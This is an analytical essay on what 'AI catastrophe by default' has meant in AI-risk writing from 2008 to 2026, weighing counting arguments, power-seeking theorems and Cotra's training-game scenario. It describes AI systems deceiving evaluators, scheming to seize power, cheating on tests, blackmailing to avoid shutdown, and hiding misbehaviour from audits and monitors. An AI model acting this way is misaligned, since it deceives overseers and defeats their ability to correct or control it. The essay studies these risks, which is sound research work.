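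His abstract has another version, in which superintelligent machines "will, if not properly managed, create catastrophic risks". This claim is weaker than the summary's, even though it uses "will" instead of "likely", because a 10% chance of catastrophe would be a catastrophic risk but wouldn't make catastrophe likely. The abstract also explicitly states a condition, bad management, which the summary only implies with the word "default".

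Nine years later, Quillette's unfavourable *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On* (2024) went further, including the line "The default outcome is (very likely) doom" in its outline of the book's reasoning. The writer later says this seems "highly likely" if one accepts Bostrom's premises, but less likely if one disputes them. "Default" here means the outcome to expect if the premises are true.

The outline also makes the premises stronger than they were. It defines "orthogonal to" human goals as "at variance with" them, but the orthogonality thesis is only that a superintelligence could have such goals. If its goals conflict with ours by definition, doom is highly likely. The writer then attacks the argument as anthropomorphic and says that a lot would have to go wrong for doom to follow. That is a reasonable reply to "very likely" but a weaker one to "plausible", because an outcome can be plausible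 even when several of the steps leading to it are doubtful.

Betz and Agar both kept the hedge "plausible", but others dropped it. Four readers are too few to establish a trend, but they show that the hedge could disappear from friendly summaries as well as hostile ones. Someone who knows the book only from such summaries may be arguing about a claim Bostrom didn't make.

### From any design to today's world

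By the 2020s some writers were stating their baselines explicitly. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, introduces the main story in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe* (Cold Takes, 2023) as his "basic default picture" of what would happen "if people pay little attention" to the problems he had described in earlier posts. He assumes that AI powerful enough to transform the world arrives while the world is otherwise much as it is today, an approach he calls "nearcasting". He compares this to asking where a ship is pointing now instead of where it will end up.

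The people in his story do make some effort. Customer-service AIs give false information, so companies penalize this in training, and it becomes rarer. Later, more capable AIs fake research data and steal money, and companies train against that too. Reported incidents fall again, but the training has rewarded AIs for not getting caught as well as for behaving honestly. One character takes the drop as proof of safety, while another suspects that the AIs have become more patient and better at hiding what they do. Research on reading an AI's internal workings could show which of them is right, but it has had far less money and attention than research on making AI more powerful.

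This business-as-usual baseline includes the ordinary repair work that companies do for commercial reasons. Shah had a similar picture in 2019 but was optimistic, because he expected researchers to fix the underlying problems, while the companies in Karnofsky's story fix only what they can observe. Shah and Karnofsky assume roughly the same amount of effort but disagree about what repairs achieve.

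Karnofsky puts his claim mildly. He uses "could" in his title, says the story is more for visualizing possibilities than for providing arguments, and thinks its details are very unlikely to match the future. Ajeya Cotra, whom he cites, had argued in 2022 for a stronger claim about what the training methods of the time would produce without specific countermeasures.

*Deadly by Default*, written in about 2024 by a MIRI employee in a personal capacity, attributes the danger to opaque systems and commercial incentives. Developers cannot see what a system aims at, so they select systems that behave well in tests, but many quite different systems could pass the same tests. Every improvement also earns developers more money. The writer favors starting again with systems that people can understand, but expects nobody to do it because there are trillions of dollars to be made by continuing with the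 current kind. For the same reason, the writer thinks developers are very unlikely to stop voluntarily, and sees the only real hope in other people getting their governments to act.

The text is more tentative than the title. The writer calls the outlook "not so good" and says it is "pretty plausible" that a superintelligence would pursue its aims relentlessly. The writer also says that an AI really trying to achieve an unintended goal would "more likely than not" end up using every bit of matter in the biosphere for it. That estimate is conditional on the AI having such a goal, so it is not an estimate of the overall likelihood of catastrophe.

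The essay also uses "by default" in its older sense. It says that gathering power and resisting changes to one's goals will appear "by default in most agentic systems" of at least human sophistication, and advises readers who want to know more to "start with Omohundro".

*The Problem* (2025), MIRI's own statement, makes its prediction conditional on a date as well as on the two conditions already described, current methods and the lack of a government halt. MIRI's research scientists expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. The date is tied to the methods because MIRI thinks there are probably ways in principle to build AI without the dangerous defects, but that nobody will find them soon. The condition about governments adds the forecast that companies will build superintelligence before the methods are good enough unless somebody stops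 them.

The reason for expecting disaster has changed too. Brundage compared Bostrom's superintelligence to a genie, which would by default do what we asked and "not what we wished we had asked". On that account, a wise enough request could save us. MIRI thinks developers are nowhere near being able to give an AI system a goal of their choosing, so the wording of the request hardly matters until somebody discovers how to do that.

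MIRI revised the page in December 2025, and the version online in 2026 still included the sentence about current methods. Some people who discussed the risk in 2026 used an ordinary forecast rather than a conditional baseline. The p(doom) that Axios explained to its readers that year is one example.

### What the title of the 2025 book means

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title's only condition is that somebody builds superintelligence. The book's central sentence, which Lawfare quotes in full, adds the conditions that the builder uses "anything remotely like current techniques" and has anything remotely like the present understanding of AI. Under those conditions, they write, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die".

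Soares added the same conditions on the podcast Clearer Thinking. When the host asked whether superhuman AI would kill us all if we built it, he said yes, if we built it with "anything remotely like modern methods" and anything like our present understanding. *Book Review*, a LessWrong review of the book, adds similar conditions to the book's title in brackets: "under anything like present conditions using anything close to current techniques". "Present conditions" is vaguer than anything in the book's own sentence, and could cover law and politics as well as engineering.

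*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page on the book's website, says that the book's title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude". It compares the title to shouting "Don't drink that! You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink a vial of poison. A brilliant doctor might just save the friend, but the warning would still be sensible. It is also conditional, since the friend can put the vial down.

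I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* calls the book's absolute statements a little off-putting and quotes the words that follow the central sentence: "We do not mean that as hyperbole." The authors mean literally that everyone would die, and they think this extremely probable but not certain, which is consistent with the website. But readers who had only the book's sentence could hardly have guessed that the authors weren't certain, because "will die" has no hedge. Yudkowsky seems to have accepted that drawback. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that he thought some people might be turned off, but that "someone, at some point, just has to say what's actually happening".

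The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website adds a condition about policy, saying that our loved ones will die, "with very high probability", if the international community doesn't intervene. The poison comparison alone doesn't support this prediction, because it only covers what happens to someone who drinks. To predict a death, one also has to expect the friend to ignore the shout and drink.

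### Whether the baseline moved

These texts can be read, with some justification, as a progression. In 2008 Omohundro made his claim about systems "of any design", while MIRI and the 2025 book later limited theirs to something like today's techniques. Nobody knew in 2008 which techniques would lead to superintelligence, but by 2025 there was an obvious candidate. Most recently, the claim has been about the absence of government policy.

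Yudkowsky is the best single comparison because he wrote at both ends of the period. In 2008 he warned against generalizing about AIs and discussed how particular designs might fail. In 2025 he and Soares generalized about every system that might be built with anything like current techniques. Their claim covers fewer designs than Omohundro's did, but they make it far more confidently than Yudkowsky made any claim in his 2008 chapter.

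The history doesn't fit these three stages neatly, however. Hibbard and Yudkowsky were already arguing about a specific training method in 2006. Shah's 2019 baseline, in which longtermists do no extra work, doesn't belong to any of the stages. MIRI states the condition about methods and the condition about policy in the same document, so the second did not replace the first.

The underlying argument may not have changed much either. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of the 2025 book, finds that roughly the first two thirds of the book repeat a story that circulated on mailing lists and blogs mostly between 2005 and 2008. If so, the book adds new conditions to an old argument.

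The later texts are also a poor sample of how people in general use the word. *The Problem*, the 2025 book and *Deadly by Default* all come from people at MIRI, which campaigns for governments to halt AI development, so their baselines unsurprisingly include governments failing to do so. Shah used "by default" in December 2025 to mean something like "probably", with no reference to policy. The MIRI texts are therefore better evidence that MIRI's thinking changed than that the word's meaning did.

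A clearer change is in who is supposed to prevent the catastrophe. Omohundro addressed his "unless" to designers, who he hoped would build human values into their systems. Karnofsky's "if people pay little attention" covers a wider group, including the companies that decide what to fund. *Deadly by Default* and MIRI no longer expect developers to solve the problem in time or to stop on their own, so they look to governments.

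The table gives the baseline and strength of each version, including the two later summaries of Bostrom.

| Year | Text | Baseline | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Omohundro | Advanced AI of any design, without careful countermeasures | Drives "will" appear; no probability of catastrophe |
| 2008 | Yudkowsky | Programmers choose the wrong target, or their code misses it | Could be fatal; not inevitable |
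| 2014 | Armstrong and colleagues | Generic AI, not exceptionally well programmed | Could be dangerous: solid; likely to be: needs more assumptions |
| 2014 | Bostrom | An intelligence explosion, with goals nobody has successfully chosen | "Plausible" |
| 2015 | Brundage on Bostrom | Superintelligence; in the abstract, without proper management | "Likely"; in the abstract, "catastrophic risks" |
| 2023 | Cold Takes (Karnofsky) | A world like today's, with routine repairs and little attention to deeper risks | "Could" |
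| About 2024 | *Deadly by Default* | Opaque methods and commercial incentives, without government action | Title categorical; text "plausible" to "more likely than not" |
| 2024 | Quillette on Bostrom | Bostrom's premises are true | "Very likely", "highly likely" |
| 2025 | MIRI | Roughly current methods; separately, no government halt | Extinction is "the" default and the expected outcome |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares | Roughly current techniques and understanding; on the website, no international intervention | "Will die"; on the website, very probable but not certain |

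## The argument from what an unguided optimizer would do

The best-known argument for the unguided-optimization reading is the one in Bostrom's 2014 book, though he doesn't set it out step by step. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, a 2024 paper that tests the argument with decision theory, notes that Bostrom offers only "the outlines of an argument" and hedges most of his claims. The outlines are clear enough to number:

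1. The first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and with it the power to shape the future of life on Earth.
2. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal, so nobody can assume that it would care about people.
3. For most final goals, it would probably have reasons to acquire as many resources as it could.
4. People consist of useful matter, and they need many other resources to stay alive.

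It follows that the first superintelligence could have both the power and a reason to do things that kill everyone.

### Where "could" becomes "would by default"

These premises support the claim that a catastrophe could happen, but not that it would. The first two are about what is possible. The third is about what is likely, but it covers only the reasons a system would have, not what it would do. Predicting a catastrophe requires a probability for each step. Suppose the first superintelligence has a 60% chance of gaining the power, a 70% chance of having goals that leave people out, and then an 80% chance of acting on its reasons. The probability of catastrophe is then about 34%, which might justify calling it "a plausible default outcome" but hardly "the default outcome".

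The change happens in a single step of Betz's argument map. His main thesis keeps Bostrom's "plausible", but in the step that supports it, a superintelligence is "likely to bring under control all resources on Earth". That "likely" comes from his version of premise 3, in which all superintelligent systems, "no matter what their final goals", probably try to get as many physical resources as possible. If this were true of every goal, even a system that cared about people would strip the planet of resources. But Betz also attributes to Bostrom the view that choosing a system's motives is the only kind of control that could prevent a takeover. Some goals must therefore be exceptions, and the probability of catastrophe depends on how likely a system is to have one of them.

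Premise 2 gives no figure for that. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, addresses this by imagining that people program a superintelligence with a random goal. Desirable goals are "a tiny subset of all possible goals", he writes, so a system with a random goal is very unlikely to be beneficial. He also describes the orthogonality thesis as the claim that there is no correlation between intelligence and good goals, which is stronger than Bostrom's claim that almost any combination of intelligence and goals is possible. Even if Bostrom is right, more intelligent systems could still be more likely to have good goals.

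### Counting goals

McAleese's reasoning is a counting argument, which infers that an outcome is likely because most of the possible cases lead to it. To state it exactly, let G be the set of goals a system might end up with and H the harmful ones among them. Let μ be a probability measure on G, which means that it gives each goal a weight of zero or more and the weights add up to 1. Then

P(harmful goal) = Σ μ(g), summed over every g in H.

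Suppose there are 1,000 possible goals and only 10 are acceptable. If every goal has the same weight, the probability of a harmful one is 990 in 1,000, or 99%. Now suppose training makes each acceptable goal 200 times as likely as each harmful one. The acceptable goals have a combined weight of 10 × 200 = 2,000, against 990 for the harmful ones, and the probability of a harmful goal falls to 990 / 2,990, or about 33%.

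The list of goals is the same in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the measure. In this example, training has to favour acceptable goals by a factor of 99 to make the chances even, and by 9,801 to reduce the risk to 1%. The count still matters, because if only 10 goals in a million were acceptable, a factor of 200 would leave the risk at 99.8%. But a count can only show how strongly training would have to favour acceptable goals, not whether it does.

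Even "the same weight for every goal" is ambiguous, because it depends on what counts as one goal. Suppose 900 of the harmful goals are to make paperclips of 900 different lengths. Someone who counts these as one goal has 101 goals, of which 91 are harmful, and gets 90% instead of 99%.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, illustrates the problem with a puzzle called Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the edge. What is the probability that a random chord, a straight line across the circle, is longer than the triangle's side? The answer is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks a random point in the disc as the chord's midpoint. Each method treats a different set of possibilities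 as equally likely, so "random" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a method.

A commenter objected that the choice hardly matters for AI, because almost any sensible way of spreading probability over goals gives friendly ones a tiny share unless one deliberately adds a lot of specific information to favour them. The post's writer called this a counting argument about counting arguments. They replied that hardly any of the possible DNA sequences for an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has produced plenty of clever animals with legs because it doesn't pick sequences at random. The writer thought nobody knows how hard it is to build a selection process that reliably produces systems that don't kill us.

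That seems right, and it applies to optimists too. Evolution favoured legs in mice because legs are useful to them. Someone who expects training to favour harmless goals needs a comparable reason. The writer accepted that counting gives some evidence, but thought it should carry less weight the more the counting method differs from how developers train AI systems.

### Theorems about resources and power

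The counting argument works only if most goals are harmful, and the usual reason for thinking so is instrumental convergence. Several researchers have tried to formalize that idea mathematically.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) model a universe divided into regions. An agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores, and chooses the plan with the highest total. It can take resources from one region and use them in another. Suppose the agent is indifferent to some region, so it gives every state of that region the same score. Suppose also that it can extract resources there by a method that returns at least as many resources as it uses, and that these resources let it score higher elsewhere than it could without them. Then every optimal plan takes resources from that region.

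The result also holds for an agent that cares a little about the region. Suppose the agent can score 100 elsewhere without the region's resources and 130 with them. If the region's own state can change the total by at most 20, every optimal plan still takes the resources. The theorem no longer guarantees this if the region's state can change the total by 40.

They also give a toy example in which every region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a digit to get a unit of energy, and spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. If it is indifferent to a region, and there are enough 0s to turn into 1s elsewhere, it burns all of that region's digits or all but one. If it cares about the region, it burns digits there or turns them into 1s, and leaves at most a single 0. In either case, anyone who lived there and liked the original pattern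 would lose it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer people who think a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because space has far more energy. An agent that can have both will take both, unless extracting Earth's resources uses more than it yields. It will also trade with people only as long as trade gets it more than force would.

The model has no probability distribution over goals. The theorems are about an agent that already cares nothing, or too little, about what happens where people live. To conclude that such an agent would be dangerous, Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on the further claim that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. They also assume that the agent finds the best possible plan, which they admit would require something close to omniscience. The model can't show when a more limited agent would start behaving this way.

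*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2019) addresses how many goals lead to a given behaviour. It uses a standard model in which an agent moves from state to state by choosing actions and receives a reward in each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible.

Suppose an agent can either switch itself off, which leaves it in one state forever, or stay on and settle in any of three other states, and that it cares only about where it ends up. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The off state gets the highest reward in 6 of these, so the agent does best by staying on in the other 18, or 75%. This is true for any four different rewards, and it is the sense in which "most" reward functions favour staying on. With 99 other states instead of three, the share would be 99%.

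Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can move at once from a state to either of two others and stay there, the first state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. Their theorems show that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make seeking power optimal for most reward functions, and that many environments where somebody can shut the agent down have these symmetries.

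The result covers a whole space of reward functions, but a developer chooses only one. If the developer rewards only being switched off, the optimal policy is to switch off. The result also depends on how patient the agent is, because having more options later makes no difference to an agent that cares only about its next reward. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones, but both works make "no claims about when large-scale AI power-seeking behavior could become plausible".

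Gallow assumes outright that a superintelligence, which he calls Sia, has random goals. He represents her desires by giving a number to every way the world could be, spreads probability over all the possible sets of numbers, and asks whether she is more likely than chance to choose a particular act. This is a low bar, because if she has ten options, an act with a 12% probability passes even though she would do something else 88% of the time.

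Even so, he finds only three biases. Sia tends to prefer acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her current desires, and acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards surviving, improving herself, developing new technology or acquiring resources, and concludes that the three biases "at best weakly support" the claim that superintelligence is likely to lead to existential catastrophe.

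In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that Bostrom's statement of instrumental convergence conflates the claim that something would be useful to an agent with the claim that the agent is likely to pursue it. Being a billionaire might help Thorstad achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, if an AI's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to amass resources would just delay the milk.

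The bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. According to the 2025 paper *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, an agent that drops a goal is not being irrational, because it no longer has the goal it is neglecting the means to. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin raises the more basic difficulty that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal, such as making the agent more likely to achieve it.

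Gallow and Turner's group both consider a very wide range of goals but disagree about survival, partly, it seems, because they describe being switched off differently. In the four-state example, it is one state with one reward. But Sia's desires are about the whole world, which could go on in a great many ways after she is switched off, and she might like some of those best. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said that the place to object was his probability distribution over Sia's desires, and asked his critics which one they would use instead.

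His result doesn't make a random-goal superintelligence safe. If Sia could bring about any state of the world, and her favourite were picked at random, it probably wouldn't be one with people in it. That would be fatal even if she had no special interest in resources. But this is another counting argument, about outcomes instead of goals, and it has the same problem of how to weight the possibilities.

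### The objection from overfitting

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) attack the counting arguments about trained systems in a report on scheming by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. A scheming AI pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later. One of these arguments is that a schemer could have almost any goal, while other systems need fairly specific goals to do well in training. There are "more" schemers in this sense, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce one.

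Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument that leads to a false conclusion. In one experiment, researchers trained a neural network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible problems. An astronomical number of functions give the right answers to those 992, and nearly all of them give wrong answers to most of the rest. Judging by the number of such functions, the network should have memorized its training problems and failed on new ones, a fault called overfitting. But networks trained on this task learn to solve problems that weren't in their training data.

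Bad networks are possible. Another group of researchers made some on purpose by rewarding a network for doing badly on a second set of examples. These networks were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Their parameters were also quite similar to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds, so ordinary training doesn't produce bad networks even though there are many close to the good ones.

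Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Applied carelessly, the rule gives every event a probability of 50%, because it either happens or doesn't.

Defenders of counting replied in the comments that the essay counts functions when it should count settings of a network's parameters, the many adjustable numbers that its behaviour depends on. A simple rule like addition needs only some of the parameters, and the rest can take almost any value, so far more settings produce addition than produce any particular table of memorized answers. Counting settings therefore correctly predicts that networks generalize.

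This answers the parody of the counting argument, but it doesn't settle what a better count would show about goals. Steven Byrnes argued that a better count would still give reason to worry. He said that helpfulness may be a fairly simple goal, but so is a design that leaves the goal blank and fills it in with whatever happens to be in memory. The single simplest goal, he added, would be something useless like maximizing blackness. He conceded that counting would be negligible evidence if there were other reasons to think AI systems couldn't scheme. He also conceded that scheming takes more computation than honesty, which is some evidence against scheming.

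Another commenter asked what counting goals contributes once they are weighted by simplicity. We can infer that a lottery ticket will probably lose from the fact that most tickets lose, but only because every ticket has the same chance. A defender replied that some weighting is always necessary and that most goals are misaligned under every reasonable weighting. That may be true, but the defender did not derive it from how neural networks learn.

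Belrose and Pope show that one can't infer what training will produce just by counting possibilities. But they also put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI at "perhaps 0.1% or less". Refuting the main arguments for scheming isn't enough to justify such a low figure, which would need positive evidence that training disfavours schemers. They offer some, for example that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle cues. But they describe this evidence very briefly and leave the details for a later essay.

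Carlsmith preferred a looser version of the argument. There seem to be many ways a system could end up scheming and still do well in training, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think training avoids it. Belrose and Pope object that people could have said the same about overfitting. That is true, but it would have been reasonable to worry about overfitting before the evidence came in. The looser version is a reason to investigate scheming, but it is not enough to make scheming the default in the sense of the most likely result.

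### Goal-directedness and near misses

Belrose and Pope also doubt that AI systems have goals of the kind one could count. They think it is usually more efficient to train a network as a whole for its tasks than to have one part hold a goal and a separate part work out how to achieve it. The result, in their view, is a set of habits that people may or may not choose to describe as a goal. Shah described much the same idea in 2019 as a bundle of heuristics. If this view is right, the counting argument starts from the wrong list of possibilities.

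Katja Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, raised a related doubt in her 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, which she discussed with van der Merwe and Stafforini for their newsletter, *Future Matters*. She accepted that some AI systems would very probably pursue goals, perhaps at least as single-mindedly as people do, but objected that nobody had measured how strong the pressure towards this is. People also have incentives to pursue their goals more effectively, and perhaps they are slowly getting better at it, but this is arguably not among the main things happening in the world. She suggested asking how much of the new mental work that AI does will go towards goals, and how much of that will go towards goals people would rather avoid.

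Her other main point was about how close an AI system's values have to be to human values. She thought it plausible that an attempt to copy human values would get fairly close, compared with how much people's values differ from each other. The world might then be full of AI systems whose goals differ slightly from ours and are no more immediately deadly than the goals people already pursue.

In the example with 1,000 goals, suppose near misses are harmless, so that 200 goals are acceptable instead of 10. With equal weights, the probability of a harmful goal is 80%. If training makes each acceptable goal 200 times as likely as each of the others, the probability falls to about 2%. Near misses may also deserve much of the weight, since someone who aims at a target and misses usually hits somewhere near it.

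Whether a near miss is harmless depends on how much power the system has. Yudkowsky's smile-recognizer, for example, would do no harm until it became powerful. Grace makes a similar point with corporations, which have superhuman abilities and goals that don't match what people ultimately want, yet don't generally threaten humanity's survival. So misaligned agents with superhuman abilities are not enough for catastrophe, and the argument has to include how powerful the new agents would be. Grace thought AI might well produce agents more powerful than any corporation, and she didn't offer the comparison as a reason to expect safety. She put the probability of doom from AI at about 7%.

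### From unselected goals to trained systems

Part of the argument still holds. An agent that could remake the world as it liked, planned very well, and had goals formed without regard for human welfare would probably be fatal to people, because our survival requires many particular conditions and the agent would have no reason to maintain them. Gallow's results weaken the claim that it would hoard resources, and the ambiguity about weights makes any precise percentage arbitrary. But it is hard to think of a natural way of picking goals blindly that would often pick ones that include us.

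This claim is about unselected goals, but developers do select which goals to train for. McAleese's paper shows how easy it is to lose track of the difference. He begins with a superintelligence programmed with a random goal, and later suggests that the probability of catastrophe could be 90% or higher without prior alignment work. But a company that does no alignment work doesn't give its system a random goal. It trains the system to answer questions or write software, and the training presumably affects what the system ends up pursuing. Gallow mentions the possibility that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it might want, but sets it aside to test the rest of Bostrom's argument.

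Applying the argument to trained systems therefore requires a further premise about training. One possible premise is that training has so little control over a system's deeper goals that they might as well be random. Another is that training favours harmful goals, perhaps because they are simpler and do equally well in tests. MIRI's view of how little control developers have is close to the first. If MIRI is right, the unguided optimizer is a fair model of what companies will build. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence don't show that MIRI is right, since both would be just as true if training worked well.

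## What current training methods produce without further measures

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) that ordinary training would reward a capable AI system for deceiving people and would likely lead to an AI takeover. She used "transformative AI" to mean AI powerful enough to bring about a very different world by speeding up science and technology. Her argument does not assume that the system's goals are random.

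### Cotra's company and its model

Cotra describes a fictional company, Magma, that trains a neural network called Alex to do everything a scientist can do at a computer. Alex first learns to predict text and video and to imitate people's keystrokes. Magma then uses reinforcement learning, in which Alex attempts tasks, receives a numerical reward, and changes in whatever way would have earned more. The tasks include mathematics, games, programming and business advice. Much of the reward comes from human judgments, so Cotra calls the method "human feedback on diverse tasks". It combines techniques that developers already used in 2022, but applies them to harder tasks.

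She makes three assumptions. The first is that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, and don't pause before the models could defeat humanity. The second is that the training method keeps working as models grow, until they can do frontier research on their own. The third is that companies work hard to make models behave well in everyday situations, but take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover. If all three hold, she thinks a takeover is more likely than not.

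Cotra made the assumptions about racing and precautions to explore what would happen without further measures, so that people could discuss which measures to add. She did not intend them as forecasts, though she feared that both might prove accurate. Holden Karnofsky's companion essay, *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, makes a similarly conditional argument that disaster is likely "by default (in the absence of specific countermeasures)" if the methods of the time lead directly to powerful enough systems.

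Cotra's baseline is closer to business as usual in 2022 than to no safety effort. Magma penalizes lying, theft and lawbreaking, tests Alex for them, and retrains Alex when it fails. The baseline also assumes that companies don't become more careful as their models become more dangerous.

### Why rewarded behaviour and intended behaviour come apart

Alex gets reward for what evaluators think is good, and evaluators make mistakes. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s. If Alex worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward by keeping quiet. Modern evaluators have blind spots too, and may respond to flattery or overlook harms that are slow or spread thinly over many people.

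Suppose evaluators mark 1,000 answers and are wrong about 20 of them. A model that knows the truth and always tells it scores 980 points, while a model that says whatever the evaluators believe scores 1,000, so training favours the second model. If the evaluators never made a mistake, both models would score 1,000, and the reward still wouldn't favour honesty.

Cotra calls the higher-scoring strategy "playing the training game". It requires "situational awareness", meaning that Alex understands that it is a model in training and understands what its evaluators know and want. She expects a system that can do frontier science to work this out easily, since it will have read about machine learning and dealt with evaluators many times.

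Penalties for lying are only a partial fix. Suppose an undetected lie scores one point more than the truth, and a lie that evaluators catch scores 20 points less. Lying then raises the model's expected score whenever the chance of detection is below 1 in 21. Raising the penalty to 100 points lowers that threshold to 1 in 101. The model lies less, but the lies that still raise its expected score are the hardest to catch. For the same reason, Cotra expects that punishing a failed attempt to seize power would make Alex more patient.

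Cotra reaches the same conclusion about other ordinary measures. Magma could hire more thoughtful evaluators, ask Alex to justify its answers, vary the tasks, or set up fake opportunities to cheat. Alex would then learn to please the thoughtful evaluators, give persuasive justifications and recognize some of the fakes. She expects these measures to remove nearly all visible bad behaviour, which could convince a responsible company that Alex was ready for release.

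She excluded measures that developers had not yet used successfully on their best models. One example is giving feedback on a model's internal computation instead of its behaviour. Another is using AI systems to help people check other AI systems so reliably that oversight keeps up as the systems become more capable. She thought such measures could make training safer and wanted researchers to develop them.

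### From white lies to takeover

While Alex is in the laboratory, its deceptions do limited harm, and Cotra compares them to what advertisers and employees do all the time. Magma then puts a huge number of copies of Alex to work on research, including how to improve Alex. People can no longer follow the details, so they reward crude signs of success such as rising profits.

Cotra considers two possible motives. If Alex still pursues reward, at some point it can get more by taking control of the reward than by pleasing the people who give it. If training has left Alex with a mixture of other goals, human control would probably interfere with them. One of those goals could be to help people, and Cotra accepts that this is more likely than a random goal such as making paperclips, because helpfulness earned reward early in training. But Alex would have played the training game with almost any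 goal, so its good behaviour in the laboratory is weak evidence of which goal it has.

This last step is partly a counting argument, since it treats helpfulness as one candidate among many. Its weight depends on how strongly early training favours helpfulness, which Cotra has not measured. Her claim about the training game is better supported, but a model could still settle into honest habits that earn 980 points and never discover how to get the other 20. She replies that it would be dangerous to rely on training that is powerful enough to produce a brilliant scientist but too weak to find a strategy that consistently earns more. That reply is good if the extra reward is large and frequent, but weaker if it is small or rare.

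Cotra was not confident even in her conditional claim, and she called the exact story very unlikely. She also thought she could learn little from experiments on 2022 models, because they lacked the situational awareness to play the training game. She might have changed her view after seeing a long series of correct predictions, in many domains, of specific ways in which training fails to find the best-rewarded behaviour.

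### What happened when companies scaled up the training

Companies did go on to use much more reinforcement learning. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes the results in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Among the first heavily trained models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Leike was nervous enough in early 2025 to write an internal memo about it, which he says "didn't age well".

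Leike's main evidence of improvement is automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to make the tested model misbehave in a tempting scenario and another judges the transcript. By this measure, which he calls very imperfect, Anthropic's models improved a lot between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. To stop models from acting harmfully in scenarios like the blackmail one, Anthropic added some example data, some reinforcement-learning prompts and some synthetic data for its reward model. In Anthropic's tests, that behaviour fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on.

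These are mostly ordinary measures of the kind Cotra expected to work on visible behaviour. Bad behaviour in tests should decline whether her argument or a more optimistic one is right, so the decline is little reason to favour either.

Anthropic has also begun to use measures that Cotra's baseline excludes. A model that recognizes a test might behave well only for the test, so Leike's colleagues used methods that look inside the model to estimate how much this mattered. They also found and removed a dataset that was making Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. The final model was less aware of tests and less misaligned, and Leike's best guess is that test awareness explains only a small part of the overall improvement. Business as usual in 2026 therefore includes some of these countermeasures, so even if today's models are well aligned, that doesn't refute Cotra's claim about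 what would happen without them.

### Alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth used the word "default" for the opposite outcome. He asked whether AI would turn out to be aligned if deep learning continued on its current trajectory. He thought this plausible but unlikely, with a chance of about 10%. One of his main questions was whether a system that learns from unlabeled data would learn human values along the way.

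The AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso now argues, in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025), that models learn what is good and bad from the text they first train on, and that later training easily pushes them towards the good. He sees systems that are "really nice and somewhat naive" and that get better at following their developers' intentions as they become more capable, whereas the older theory predicted that heavy optimization would produce ruthless systems.

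Garriga-Alonso thinks much of the bad behaviour in tests comes from models guessing wrongly what people want. In one test, a trading agent based on ChatGPT bought shares on an illegal insider tip after its managers pressured it. The rate of such behaviour fell to nearly 0% when the instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. He concludes that the agent was trying to please its managers. The result is good evidence that instructions matter, but Cotra also expected models to follow instructions while people can check on them.

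He has better evidence in the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. He says that this reasoning is mostly honest, and that nobody has seen a model use it to plan to take over the world. How much this should reassure us depends on how likely a scheming model would be to write its plans down. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model is scheming. Finding no such plans lowers that probability to about 17% if a scheming model would write them down 80% of the time, but only to about 44% if it would do so 20% of the time.

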